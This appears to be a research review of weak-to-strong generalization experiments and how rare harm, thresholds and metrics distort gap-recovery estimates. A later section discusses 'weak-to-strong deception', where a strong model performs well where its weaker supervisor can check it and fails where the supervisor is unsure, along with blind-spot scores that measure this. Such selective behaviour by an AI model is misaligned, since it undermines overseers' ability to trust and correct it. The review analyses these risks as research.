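*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) reports the closest experiments on mismatched data. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in most of the data but doesn't determine the right answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The exceptions, such as a landbird by a lake, form the minority group. The study varies this group's share of the supervisor's labeled data and of the pool that the supervisor labels for the student.

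The experiments use images, and they vary the size of the minority group rather than the balance between harmful and benign examples. Both classes contain minority examples, so shrinking the minority group does not necessarily make either class rarer. In a comparable text dataset, most harmful texts might contain violent words and most benign texts might not, with coded threats and news reports about violence forming the minority.

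The theory covers regression with squared error, in which each model fits a linear layer on a fixed representation and both can represent the truth. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in completely unrelated ways and the pool is very large. Their errors are then proportional to

supervisor error: k + M × (test share − supervisor share)²

student error: 1 + M × (pool share − supervisor share)²

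The shares are the minority group's proportions in the test set, the pool and the supervisor's training data. M measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's representation, and k is one more than the number of dimensions in that representation.

Suppose k is 2, M is 20, the supervisor share is 40% and the test share is 50%. The supervisor's error is then 2.2. If the minority share in the pool is also 40%, the student's error is 1. If it is 10%, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's, and a larger pool would not help. More generally, the student improves on its supervisor whenever the two training shares match and the pool is large enough, but the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. The best pool share can differ from the supervisor share when the two models represent the groups in similar ways.

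Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of pretrained image models, training only the final layer. They measured gain as the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, on test sets with equal groups. They did not divide this gain by the gap to a ceiling, so it is not PGR. In one set of experiments, they trained the supervisor on balanced groups and increased the minority share in the pool. In the other, they trained the supervisor on the original, imbalanced groups and balanced the pool.

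| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: pairs that gained more with a larger pool share | Imbalanced supervisor: pairs that gained less with a balanced pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ (faces, age and gender) | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 (objects and backgrounds) | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

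More surprisingly, the last column shows that a balanced pool usually reduced the gain when the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, even though the test set was also balanced. A team that balances its pool without considering the supervisor's training data may therefore make recovery worse.

Because the study reports only accuracy, its results could include both errors in ranking and errors from a poorly placed threshold. Three of the datasets have the same class shares in their imbalanced and balanced versions, so a change in class prevalence can't explain their results. But in the Waterbirds dataset, by the paper's counts, waterbirds are 23% of the imbalanced set and 50% of the balanced one, so part of the change there could come from thresholds.

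### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the part of the pool about which the student is most confident and train the student on it again, still using the weak labels. The second round uses generalized cross-entropy,

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the student gives to the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q limits the penalty for confidently disagreeing with a weak label. If p is 1%, the penalty is 4.61 with ordinary cross-entropy and 1.37 with q at 0.7.

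The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10% when the supervisor's data were balanced and by 32% when they were imbalanced.

Selecting confident examples mattered most when the supervisor had learned from imbalanced groups and the pool was balanced. Using the whole pool instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while replacing the generalized loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. In this setting, nearly all the confident examples came from the majority group, so selecting them made the pool more like the supervisor's training data.

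When harm is rare, the same selection could remove most of the harmful texts. Suppose the student in the running example is calibrated to a pool of 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them harmful. It is most confident about the texts with the lowest scores. If the team kept the most confident 20%, only about 10 of those 20,000 texts would be harmful. Selecting from each predicted class separately might avoid this, but few or no texts would have a probability of harm above 0.5 and so be predicted harmful.

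On Waterbirds, the team's method improved average accuracy by 5.2 and 5.9 percentage points more than the confidence loss did in the two settings. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was less than 4 points in both, which implies that the confidence loss raised worst-group accuracy by about 6% with a balanced supervisor and 29% with an imbalanced one. A supervisor that has seen only 23% waterbirds may label too few images as waterbirds, and a loss that treats half of each batch as positive could correct that. This would be an example of manufactured recovery in real data. But the confidence loss might also have improved the ranking, and we can't tell which happened from accuracy alone.

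### Tuning thresholds on a trusted sample

The most direct fix is to choose a threshold for each model using a small sample with correct labels. All three models need this step. If researchers tune only the student's threshold, they reproduce the manufactured case, in which PGR rises because the student has a better threshold than its supervisor.

Choosing a threshold for balanced accuracy takes few labels, because balanced accuracy changes slowly near the best threshold. Suppose the team assumes that harmful and benign scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, and sets the threshold halfway between the two sample means. With 20 harmful and 20 benign texts, the student's expected loss from missing the best threshold is about 0.3 points, compared with a 15-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. At 1% prevalence, however, finding 20 harmful texts by random sampling takes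 about 2,000 labels. Setting a threshold for a very low false positive rate takes many more benign texts.

It seems reasonable to tune thresholds on a small sample with correct labels, as long as researchers report the sample's size and also give the PGR at the original thresholds. Burns and colleagues describe using correct labels to decide when to stop training as cheating, and one could object that using them to tune thresholds also defeats the purpose of a weak-to-strong experiment. But a threshold is a single number that can't change the order of any two texts, so tuning it gives the student very little information about what harm is.

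The repair assumes that the sample resembles the texts on which the detector will run. If a new kind of harm appears, the old threshold may no longer be the best, but moving it usually leaves most of the damage. Suppose the ceiling's mean score is 2 for the old harmful texts and 1 for the new ones. If all harm is of the new kind, its balanced accuracy at the old threshold falls from 84.1% to 67.1%. A new threshold of 0.5 would raise it to only 69.1%, so about 15 of the 17 lost points come from worse ranking.

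### Correcting for a known base rate

If a team knows the share of harmful texts in the training pool and in the test set, the log-odds correction can move the thresholds without new labels. It fixes all three cases. In the first, correcting from 12% to 50% adds 2 to the student's log odds, which moves its threshold from 2 to 1 and raises PGR to 1. In the second, correcting the supervisor from 18% to 50% moves its threshold to 0.5, and PGR falls to 0. In the third, correcting every model to 1% gives the student and the ceiling the same threshold, 3.30, so PGR is 1, although the gap to recover is only 0.05 points.

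The correction still assumes calibrated probabilities and label shift, meaning that only the base rate changes. A student trained on noisy weak labels may not be calibrated, and the label-shift assumption fails if the mix of harmful texts also changes.

For example, suppose slang appears in 2% of benign texts, 10% of threats and no scams. In the balanced training data, 10% of the harmful texts were threats and 90% were scams, so 1% of harmful texts contained slang. Now threats make up 90% of harmful texts, the share with slang is 9%, and prevalence has fallen to 1%. For a text about which the detector knows only that it contains slang:

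| | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| After the base-rate correction | 0.5 to 99 | 0.5% |
| True value | 4.5 to 99 | 4.3% |

The correction adjusted the odds properly for the overall prevalence, but it didn't account for slang becoming nine times as common among harmful texts. A team that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms should flag any text with more than about a 2% probability of harm, so it would wrongly leave all of these texts unflagged.

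### Estimating the base rate from unlabeled data

When nobody knows the new base rate, a team can estimate it from the share of texts that the detector flags. Since that share is π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The detector from the first section has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If it flags 5.75% of new texts, the estimated prevalence is (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1%. If it flags 8.75%, the estimate is 5%. With 100,000 unlabeled texts, sampling error in the share flagged gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

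Errors in the two rates are a bigger problem. If the true false positive rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate rises from 1% to 1.7%. If it is 4%, the estimate is negative. Even if the false positive rate is measured on 10,000 correctly labeled benign texts, its uncertainty alone would give the prevalence estimate a standard error of about 0.3 points. Labeling 10,000 random texts and counting the harmful ones would give a standard error of 0.1 points. For rare harm, the indirect method is therefore mainly useful when a team already has a labeled sample and wants to track prevalence over time without labeling more.

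A wrong base-rate estimate can also affect training. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) analyzes a method that learns from pairs of unlabeled examples and from how much likelier one of each pair is to be positive. The method needs the base rate, and any error in it adds to the paper's bound on the learned classifier's error. The method can still converge on the best classifier available to it if the base-rate estimate converges on the true value as the data grow and the total error in the pairwise information grows more slowly than the number of pairs. However, a fixed error in the base rate would remain in the bound as data were added, and an error of one percentage point is as large as the base rate when 1% of texts are harmful.

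The estimate also assumes that recall and the false positive rate have not changed. That assumption is least likely to hold when people have found a new way to cause harm, which may be why harm has become more common. Suppose prevalence doubles from 1% to 2% because of a new kind of harmful text that the detector flags only as often as benign text. The detector still flags 5.75% of all texts, and the estimate stays at 1%. Conversely, if more news reports about violence raise the false positive rate to 6%, the estimate rises to 2.3% without any increase in harm.

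Correct labels for a few unflagged texts could reveal the new kind of harm. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged texts would contain about 2 harmful ones before the change and about 12 after it, and most of those 12 would be of the kind that the detector misses.

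## Is poor recovery on safety traits real or an artifact of measurement?

In several weak-to-strong experiments, students recovered little of the gap on human preferences, fairness and other traits that matter for safety. Weak labels may fail to bring out these traits. Alternatively, the scores may understate what the students learned because harmful examples were rare, thresholds were badly placed, samples were small, or the metric did not suit the trait.

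Rare classes and thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because recovery has also been poor in experiments that involve neither.

### Preference pairs

Burns and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of ChatGPT responses that people had compared, where neither prevalence nor a threshold can lower PGR. Students still usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Training the strong model further on unlabeled text helped most, but the team still describes its reward-model results as poor.

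Random disagreement among the people who supplied the preferences can't explain this either. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

Random errors in the test labels move all three accuracies toward 50% in the same proportion, so PGR stays the same. Suppose the true accuracies are 70% for the supervisor, 72% for the student and 90% for the ceiling. With a quarter of the labels wrong, they measure as 60%, 61% and 70%, and PGR is 0.1 in both cases. However, the noise makes the gap harder to measure, because the gap halves while the sampling error stays about the same.

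A more serious possibility is that the ceiling learned something other than quality. If raters favored long responses, for example, training on their labels would teach the ceiling to favor them too, which would raise its score. A student whose supervisor had not learned this preference would score below the ceiling even if it recognized good responses just as well.

These results date from 2023, and later work shows they depend on the training method. Wen and colleagues raised PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97 without changing the models or the target. Their weak labels evidently contained enough information for nearly full recovery, but earlier methods had not used it.

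In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied pairs specifically about harmlessness and others about helpfulness, using three datasets of each kind. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on soft labels from models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested each student on pairs from its own dataset and, separately, on pairs from the other datasets of the same kind.

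The gains were often small and did not always carry over to other datasets. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset, RAIL. Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the strong model rely more on features of one dataset and less on general ones. They therefore added a penalty for changing the model's internal representation of the responses. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

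Because these are pairs, a shift in prevalence can't explain the weak transfer. However, datasets may define "harmless" differently, so a small gain on RAIL doesn't necessarily mean the student failed to learn what Anthropic's raters meant by the word.

### Poor recovery on ordinary tasks

Poor recovery also occurs on tasks unrelated to safety. Lang and colleagues tested BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, with balanced classes. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, accuracy was 64.9% for the supervisor, 65.9% for the student and 89.9% for the ceiling. The PGR was therefore 0.04, compared with 0.46 on science questions. The gap between supervisor and ceiling on BoolQ is 25 points, so a small denominator doesn't explain the low PGR. Three alternative training losses made the student worse than its supervisor.

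A better supervisor, with 78.9% accuracy, raised PGR on BoolQ to 0.18. Since recovery varies this much on ordinary tasks, a PGR of 0.1 on a harm task would be weak evidence that poor recovery is specific to safety without a comparison to an ordinary task of similar difficulty.

Changes in the data can cause poor recovery on ordinary tasks too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, supervisors trained on clean photographs labeled corrupted ones, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. In the paper's safety version of this problem, supervisors learned from pairs about helpfulness and then labeled pairs about harmlessness. A method that learns which of several supervisors to rely on improved the preference results by 33% over the best alternative. The score was how often GPT-4o preferred the student's responses, so it doesn't measure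 whether the student can detect harm.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four other traits pass from a weak model to a strong one. Its main experiments used Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. The paper compared ordinary training with training that adds a term to encourage the trait, first for the weak model only and then for both.

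A trait passed their test if the student was better than its supervisor and the ceiling was better than the student:

| Trait | Measure | Ordinary training | Extra term for supervisor | Extra term for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Gap between the sexes in predictions of high income | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to new writing styles | Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to adversarial changes | Accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |
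| Privacy | Share of private training text that an attacker can extract | No | No | No |

The fairness result suggests that poor recovery is real. Students became fairer than their supervisors only when their own training directly rewarded fairness, so the weak labels alone were not enough.

The test, however, measures whether a student surpasses its supervisor, not whether it inherits the trait. When the fairness term was added only to the supervisor's training, both models became fairer than under ordinary training. Similarly, an extra term for adversarial robustness raised the supervisor's accuracy on adversarially altered text from 71% to 78%, and the student also improved but did not overtake it. If the supervisor is already fair or robust, a PGR of zero may be what a developer wants.

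The fairness measure also depends on the threshold. It is the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the model predicts to earn more than $50,000 a year, so a model that predicted a high income for nobody would look perfectly fair. Pawelczyk and colleagues report improvements of up to 3 percentage points, which they equate to a 60% reduction, so the gap must have fallen from about 5 points to 2. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%, so an extreme change of threshold is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Comparing the models at thresholds that give the same overall share of high-income predictions would remove this doubt.

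PGR is a poor fit for privacy because a positive value means improvement only if the ceiling is better than the supervisor, and larger models tend to memorize more of their training text. When both models were trained with the extra term, an attacker could extract 14% of the tested text from the supervisor and 26% from the student. The ceiling was no more private than the supervisor. If the ceiling's figure had been 40%, for example, PGR would have been (14 − 26)/(14 − 40), or 0.46, even though the student leaks nearly twice as much as the supervisor.

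Each privacy score measures how much a model reveals about its own training set, so the scores for different models also come from different data. The supervisor's extra privacy term protected the supervisor's data, not the new texts the student trained on, so it is unsurprising that this term alone lowered the student's extraction rate only from 45% to 44%.

### Errors where the supervisor is unsure

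A student can have a good average score and still fail on the cases its supervisor understands least. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worry that a strong model could behave well where its supervisor can check it and badly elsewhere, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

The experiments used CAI-Harmless, a dataset of response pairs labeled for harmlessness, split into three sets of 4,000 pairs for the supervisor, the student and the test. The models came from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with Mistral-7B added in later experiments. One student trained only on the weak labels. A second also had a conflicting goal, introduced through either a direct reward for harmful predictions or 4,000 extra pairs about helpfulness.

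A pair is lost if the first student got it right and the second got it wrong. The deception score is the share of lost pairs that the strong model "knows" and the supervisor doesn't. A model knows a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%.

In the reward-model experiments, students were more accurate than their supervisors in most cases, but the deception scores were all around 0.2 or higher. Some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. The scores rose as the strong model improved and fell as the supervisor improved. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) similarly reports larger gains in alignment when the two models are closer in size, though it does not measure deception.

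Using pairs rules out prevalence as the cause, but a positive deception score doesn't show that the student targeted its supervisor's weaknesses. Suppose the first student gets 2,800 pairs right, including 840 that only the strong model can answer correctly. If the conflicting goal then makes the student get 200 of the 2,800 wrong at random, about 60 of the 200 will come from the 840, for a score of 0.3. A score can also rise because a better strong model can answer more pairs correctly.

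Yang and colleagues address the second point by comparing the deception score with the share of all test pairs that only the strong model knows. The score grew faster than this share as the strong model improved, so they conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. The comparison would be more convincing if it used only the pairs the first student got right, because only those pairs can enter the score.

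Calibration matters here too, because a supervisor that rarely gives any answer a probability above 75% will be counted as "knowing" very little, even if it usually picks the right response. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern with other cut-offs, which makes their choice of 75% less of a concern. But changing the cut-off affects every model at once, so it can't correct one supervisor's overly cautious probabilities.

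Training students only on weak labels that were both correct and confident didn't reduce the deception score, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause. Training a medium-sized model on the weak labels first, then using it to supervise the strong one, helped somewhat. These results suggest a real loss of accuracy in areas the supervisor can't check, but they don't establish an intention to deceive.

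### A score that depends on the number of errors

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a related measure that needs neither a ceiling nor a second student. It is the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is unsure:

blind-spot score = confident errors where the supervisor is unsure / all student errors

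Both conditions use the same parameter, τ. The student's probability for the right answer must be below 0.5 − τ, and the supervisor's must be within τ of 0.5. If τ is 0.25, the student's probability must be below 25% and the supervisor's between 25% and 75%.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Each test set had 5,000 pairs. The experiments combined two ways of training each model: supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a separate model scores highly.

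| Training of supervisor, then student | Errors, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot score | Errors, HH-RLHF | Blind-spot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, fine-tuning | 2,494 | 0.002 | 2,491 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement | 2,513 | 0.019 | 2,802 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement, fine-tuning | 2,498 | 0.006 | 2,500 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement, reinforcement | 2,339 | 0.457 | 2,722 | 0.073 |

The score is the share of a student's errors that fall in blind spots, so it can rise when the student improves. A student that makes 2,800 errors, 450 of them in blind spots, scores 0.16. If further training corrects 1,800 of the other errors, the score rises to 0.45, although the student is much better and has no new blind-spot errors. Dividing blind-spot errors by all test pairs would give 9% both before and after the training.

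This problem doesn't explain the differences in the table, where the students' total numbers of errors are fairly similar. With τ at 0.20, the student with the highest score on PKU-SafeRLHF made 1,229 blind-spot errors, and the one trained by reinforcement learning and then fine-tuning made 77. These are 24.6% and 1.5% of all test pairs, so the difference remains large. The problem would matter more if these students were compared with much more accurate ones from another study.

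The students barely detect the safer response. Their accuracies range from 44% to 53%, and five of the eight are indistinguishable from guessing. The scoring method may be the reason. Osooli and colleagues take a model's answer to be whichever response has the higher average log probability per token, and a harmful response can be quite probable simply because it is fluent. The comparison may therefore understate how well the students can tell safer responses from harmful ones.

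The reported confidence figures are also hard to reconcile. For the student with a score of 0.457, the paper reports that the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.117 across the test pairs. But its counts of confident errors imply a standard deviation of at least 0.16, so one of the two tables is probably wrong.

Osooli and colleagues found that the score was highest where the student's confidence varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That correlation is based on only eight combinations of dataset and training method, and they call it exploratory. They also say the measure identifies risky errors but does not prove strategic intent. The study has no ceiling, so it can't show how much of any gap the students recovered.

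### Sampling error with few harmful examples

Even a well-chosen metric can give a misleading PGR if the test set contains few harmful examples. Take the running example with 50 harmful and 4,950 benign test texts. The errors below come from the student's score alone:

| Metric | Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Standard error of student's score | Resulting error in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
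| Balanced accuracy, best thresholds | 15.0 points | 3.0 points | 0.20 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 28.0 points | 5.9 points | 0.21 |

Nearly all of this error comes from the 50 harmful texts, so adding a million benign ones would hardly change the first two rows. The AUROC figure assumes normally distributed scores, as in the rest of the example. A common shortcut formula that assumes a different distribution gives a standard error of 0.034, or 0.21 in PGR.

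The other two models have sampling errors as well. For small errors,

error in PGR ≈ [student error − (1 − PGR) × supervisor error − PGR × ceiling error] / gap

If the three errors were unrelated, PGR on AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.20. The true value is 0.59, but an experiment could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.21 to 0.97.

In practice, researchers usually test all three models on the same texts, and a harmful text that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, so their errors partly cancel. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the standard error falls to about 0.10, and the likely range narrows to 0.40 to 0.78. Treating the three scores as independent would make the result look about half as precise as it is.

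Researchers can account for this by resampling the test set:

1. Draw 50 texts at random from the 50 harmful ones, allowing repeats, and draw 4,950 from the benign ones in the same way.
2. Score all three models on this sample and calculate PGR.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Using the same sample for all three models preserves the correlation between their errors. Drawing from each class separately keeps the number of harmful texts at 50. If researchers drew all 5,000 texts together, the number would usually be between about 36 and 64, and this variation would change plain accuracy and precision for reasons unrelated to the models. It belongs in the estimate only if the original test set was a random sample of traffic, so that its number of harmful texts was also random.

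If several test texts come from one conversation, they are not independent, so researchers should resample whole conversations. Resampling the test set doesn't capture differences between training runs. Le and colleagues and Osooli and colleagues both averaged their results over three random seeds, which helps, but three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary.

### When the ceiling and the supervisor nearly tie

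Very small gaps have also produced absurd PGRs on preference data. When Le and colleagues trained a Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss, its PGR on that dataset was 1,537.5%. Another student, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data with a different method, had a PGR of −1,315.4%.

We would get the first figure if the student beat its supervisor by 1.23 percentage points and the ceiling beat the supervisor by only 0.08. If the ceiling's lead were 0.58 points, PGR would fall to 212%. If the ceiling were 0.42 points below the supervisor, PGR would be −293%. The student's gain is 1.23 points in every case, so it is much more informative than any of the PGRs.

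Sampling error can easily cause changes of this size. Suppose a test has 4,000 pairs, and either the supervisor or the ceiling, but not both, is right on 10% of them. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the ceiling's true lead is also 0.5 points, it will score level with or below the supervisor in about one test in six, and PGR will be undefined or have the wrong sign.

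Averaging the accuracies before calculating PGR, as Le and colleagues did across their three seeds, is safer than averaging PGRs. But PGR is still unstable if the average gap is close to zero.

Another solution is to test a claimed recovery r without dividing:

D = (student − supervisor) − r × (ceiling − supervisor)

If the true PGR is r, D should be zero apart from sampling error. In Fieller's method, researchers calculate D and its standard error for many values of r and keep those for which D is within about two standard errors of zero. When the gap is large, this gives a finite range for PGR. When the gap is indistinguishable from zero, the range has no limit in at least one direction, which correctly indicates that the data can't determine PGR.

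A near tie can itself be a finding. If a small model trained on correct labels detects harmful responses as well as a large one does, there is no gap to recover. A low, negative or enormous PGR is then not evidence about whether weak labels can teach the trait.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Pawelczyk, Yang, Le, Osooli and their colleagues leave the rarity of harm out of their designs. Their studies show that recovery can be poor for other reasons, but they don't show how much class imbalance worsens it. To find out, researchers would have to vary the prevalence of harm in the training data and report several metrics for the same models.

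Toxicity would be a practical first task because large labeled datasets already exist. The student's pool could contain 20,000 texts, with 50%, 10% or 1% of them toxic. The number of toxic texts would then fall from 10,000 to 200 along with their share, so these pools alone couldn't separate the two effects. Two more pools could each combine 200 toxic texts with fewer benign ones, for totals of 400 and 2,000. Comparing these with the 1% pool would show the effect of imbalance when the number of toxic texts stays the same.

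For each pool, the strong model would train separately on four sets of labels:

- correct labels, to provide the ceiling;
- the supervisor's soft labels;
- the supervisor's hard labels;
- correct labels flipped at random until their error rates in each class match those of the hard labels.

The last set would show how much of the loss comes from the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes and how much from their number. The experiment should also use two supervisors, one trained on balanced data and one on data where 1% of the texts are toxic, because their default thresholds would be very different.

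A control task would need the same prevalences as the toxicity task, and its supervisor and ceiling should have similar AUROCs. Detecting one uncommon topic among many might work. With five training runs for each combination, the two tasks would take 350 runs of the strong model, which is feasible for a model with a few billion parameters.

Researchers could test all the models for a task on the same 2,000 positive and 20,000 negative texts, then weight the two classes to calculate results at any test prevalence, as long as the detector judges each text separately. If the gap and correlations were like those in the running example, the standard error of PGR on AUROC from test sampling would be about 0.016.

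The results should include AUROC, recall at a 1% false positive rate, log loss, and balanced accuracy at both the default and the tuned thresholds. Different patterns would support different explanations:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| PGR on AUROC stays high in every pool, but PGR at default thresholds falls as toxic texts become rarer | Students learned the distinction, and their thresholds hide it |
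| PGR on AUROC falls on both tasks as the positive class becomes rarer | Imbalance really does weaken weak supervision, whatever the task |
| PGR on AUROC is low for toxicity even in the balanced pool, but high for the control | Weak labels fail to teach this trait |
| PGR on AUROC is low for both tasks in every pool | The models or the training method are at fault, not safety or imbalance |

The second pattern would have two possible causes, and the pools with 200 positive texts could distinguish them. If PGR were just as low in the balanced pool of 400 texts, the student would probably have too few positive examples. If PGR were much lower in the pool of 20,000, the large number of benign texts would be the cause, perhaps because the supervisor's false alarms outnumber its correct detections.

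A version for deception would be harder to build, because researchers must know which statements a model had reason to believe were false. They could get such labels at any prevalence from models trained to give wrong answers on cue, like those of Mallen and colleagues. But the detector might learn to recognize the cue, so the test set should use cues that did not appear in training.
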